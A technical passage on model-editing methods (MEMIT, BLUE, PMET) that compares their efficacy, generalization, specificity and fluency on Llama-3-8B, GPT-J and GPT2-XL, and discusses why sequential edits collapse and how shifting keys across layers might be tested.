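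Li and colleagues' own test with 10,000 facts in one batch mostly fits this picture. The score again combines the first three measures:

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 93.5 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 626 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT with BLUE | 99.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 | 626 | 90.0 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.7 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 621 | 85.5 |
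| GPT-J, MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 | 97.4 | 64.9 | 616 | 84.0 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 79.6 | 65.9 | 70.0 | 626 | 71.4 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT with BLUE | 87.5 | 78.1 | 65.4 | 615 | 75.9 |

BLUE raised efficacy and generalization on all three models and lowered specificity, as a stronger edit would. On GPT-J, the model Meng and colleagues used for their main results, the overall score fell slightly. The calculation doesn't predict the higher efficacy, so the early shares may lose more than half their effect as they pass through later layers, perhaps because they point in the wrong direction. Adding BLUE to PMET had the opposite effect in the same kind of batch. On GPT2-XL, generalization fell from 70.5% to 54.5% and specificity rose from 66.4% to 73.5%, as if two full changes were weaker than PMET's square-root shares.

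Plain MEMIT on Llama used the same equal shares in both tables, but the model's fluency was 626 after 10,000 facts in one batch and 437 after 2,000 facts in 20 batches. Equal shares alone therefore can't cause the collapse.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) distinguishes updates that ignore past edits, updates that protect them, and updates that reproduce the single-batch solution at every step. For one layer with fixed keys and targets, adding the past keys to MEMIT's formula reproduces the single-batch solution, because the old facts enter each update exactly as they would in one large batch. Fang and colleagues formulate their sequential version of MEMIT this way, but it still collapsed on Llama.

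Shifting keys could explain why editing extra layers helps in a single batch but does harm over a long sequence, though nobody seems to have tested this. When a new batch changes layer 4, it changes the inputs to layers 5 to 8, so an old fact may no longer produce the key under which those layers stored it. MEMIT avoids this within a single batch because it finishes the lower layers before it computes the keys for the next one. BLUE leaves only one edited layer exposed to the problem instead of four. A test could run the same sequence of batches twice, once editing layers 4 and 8 with equal shares and once editing all five layers with separately computed changes, and measure how far the old keys move.
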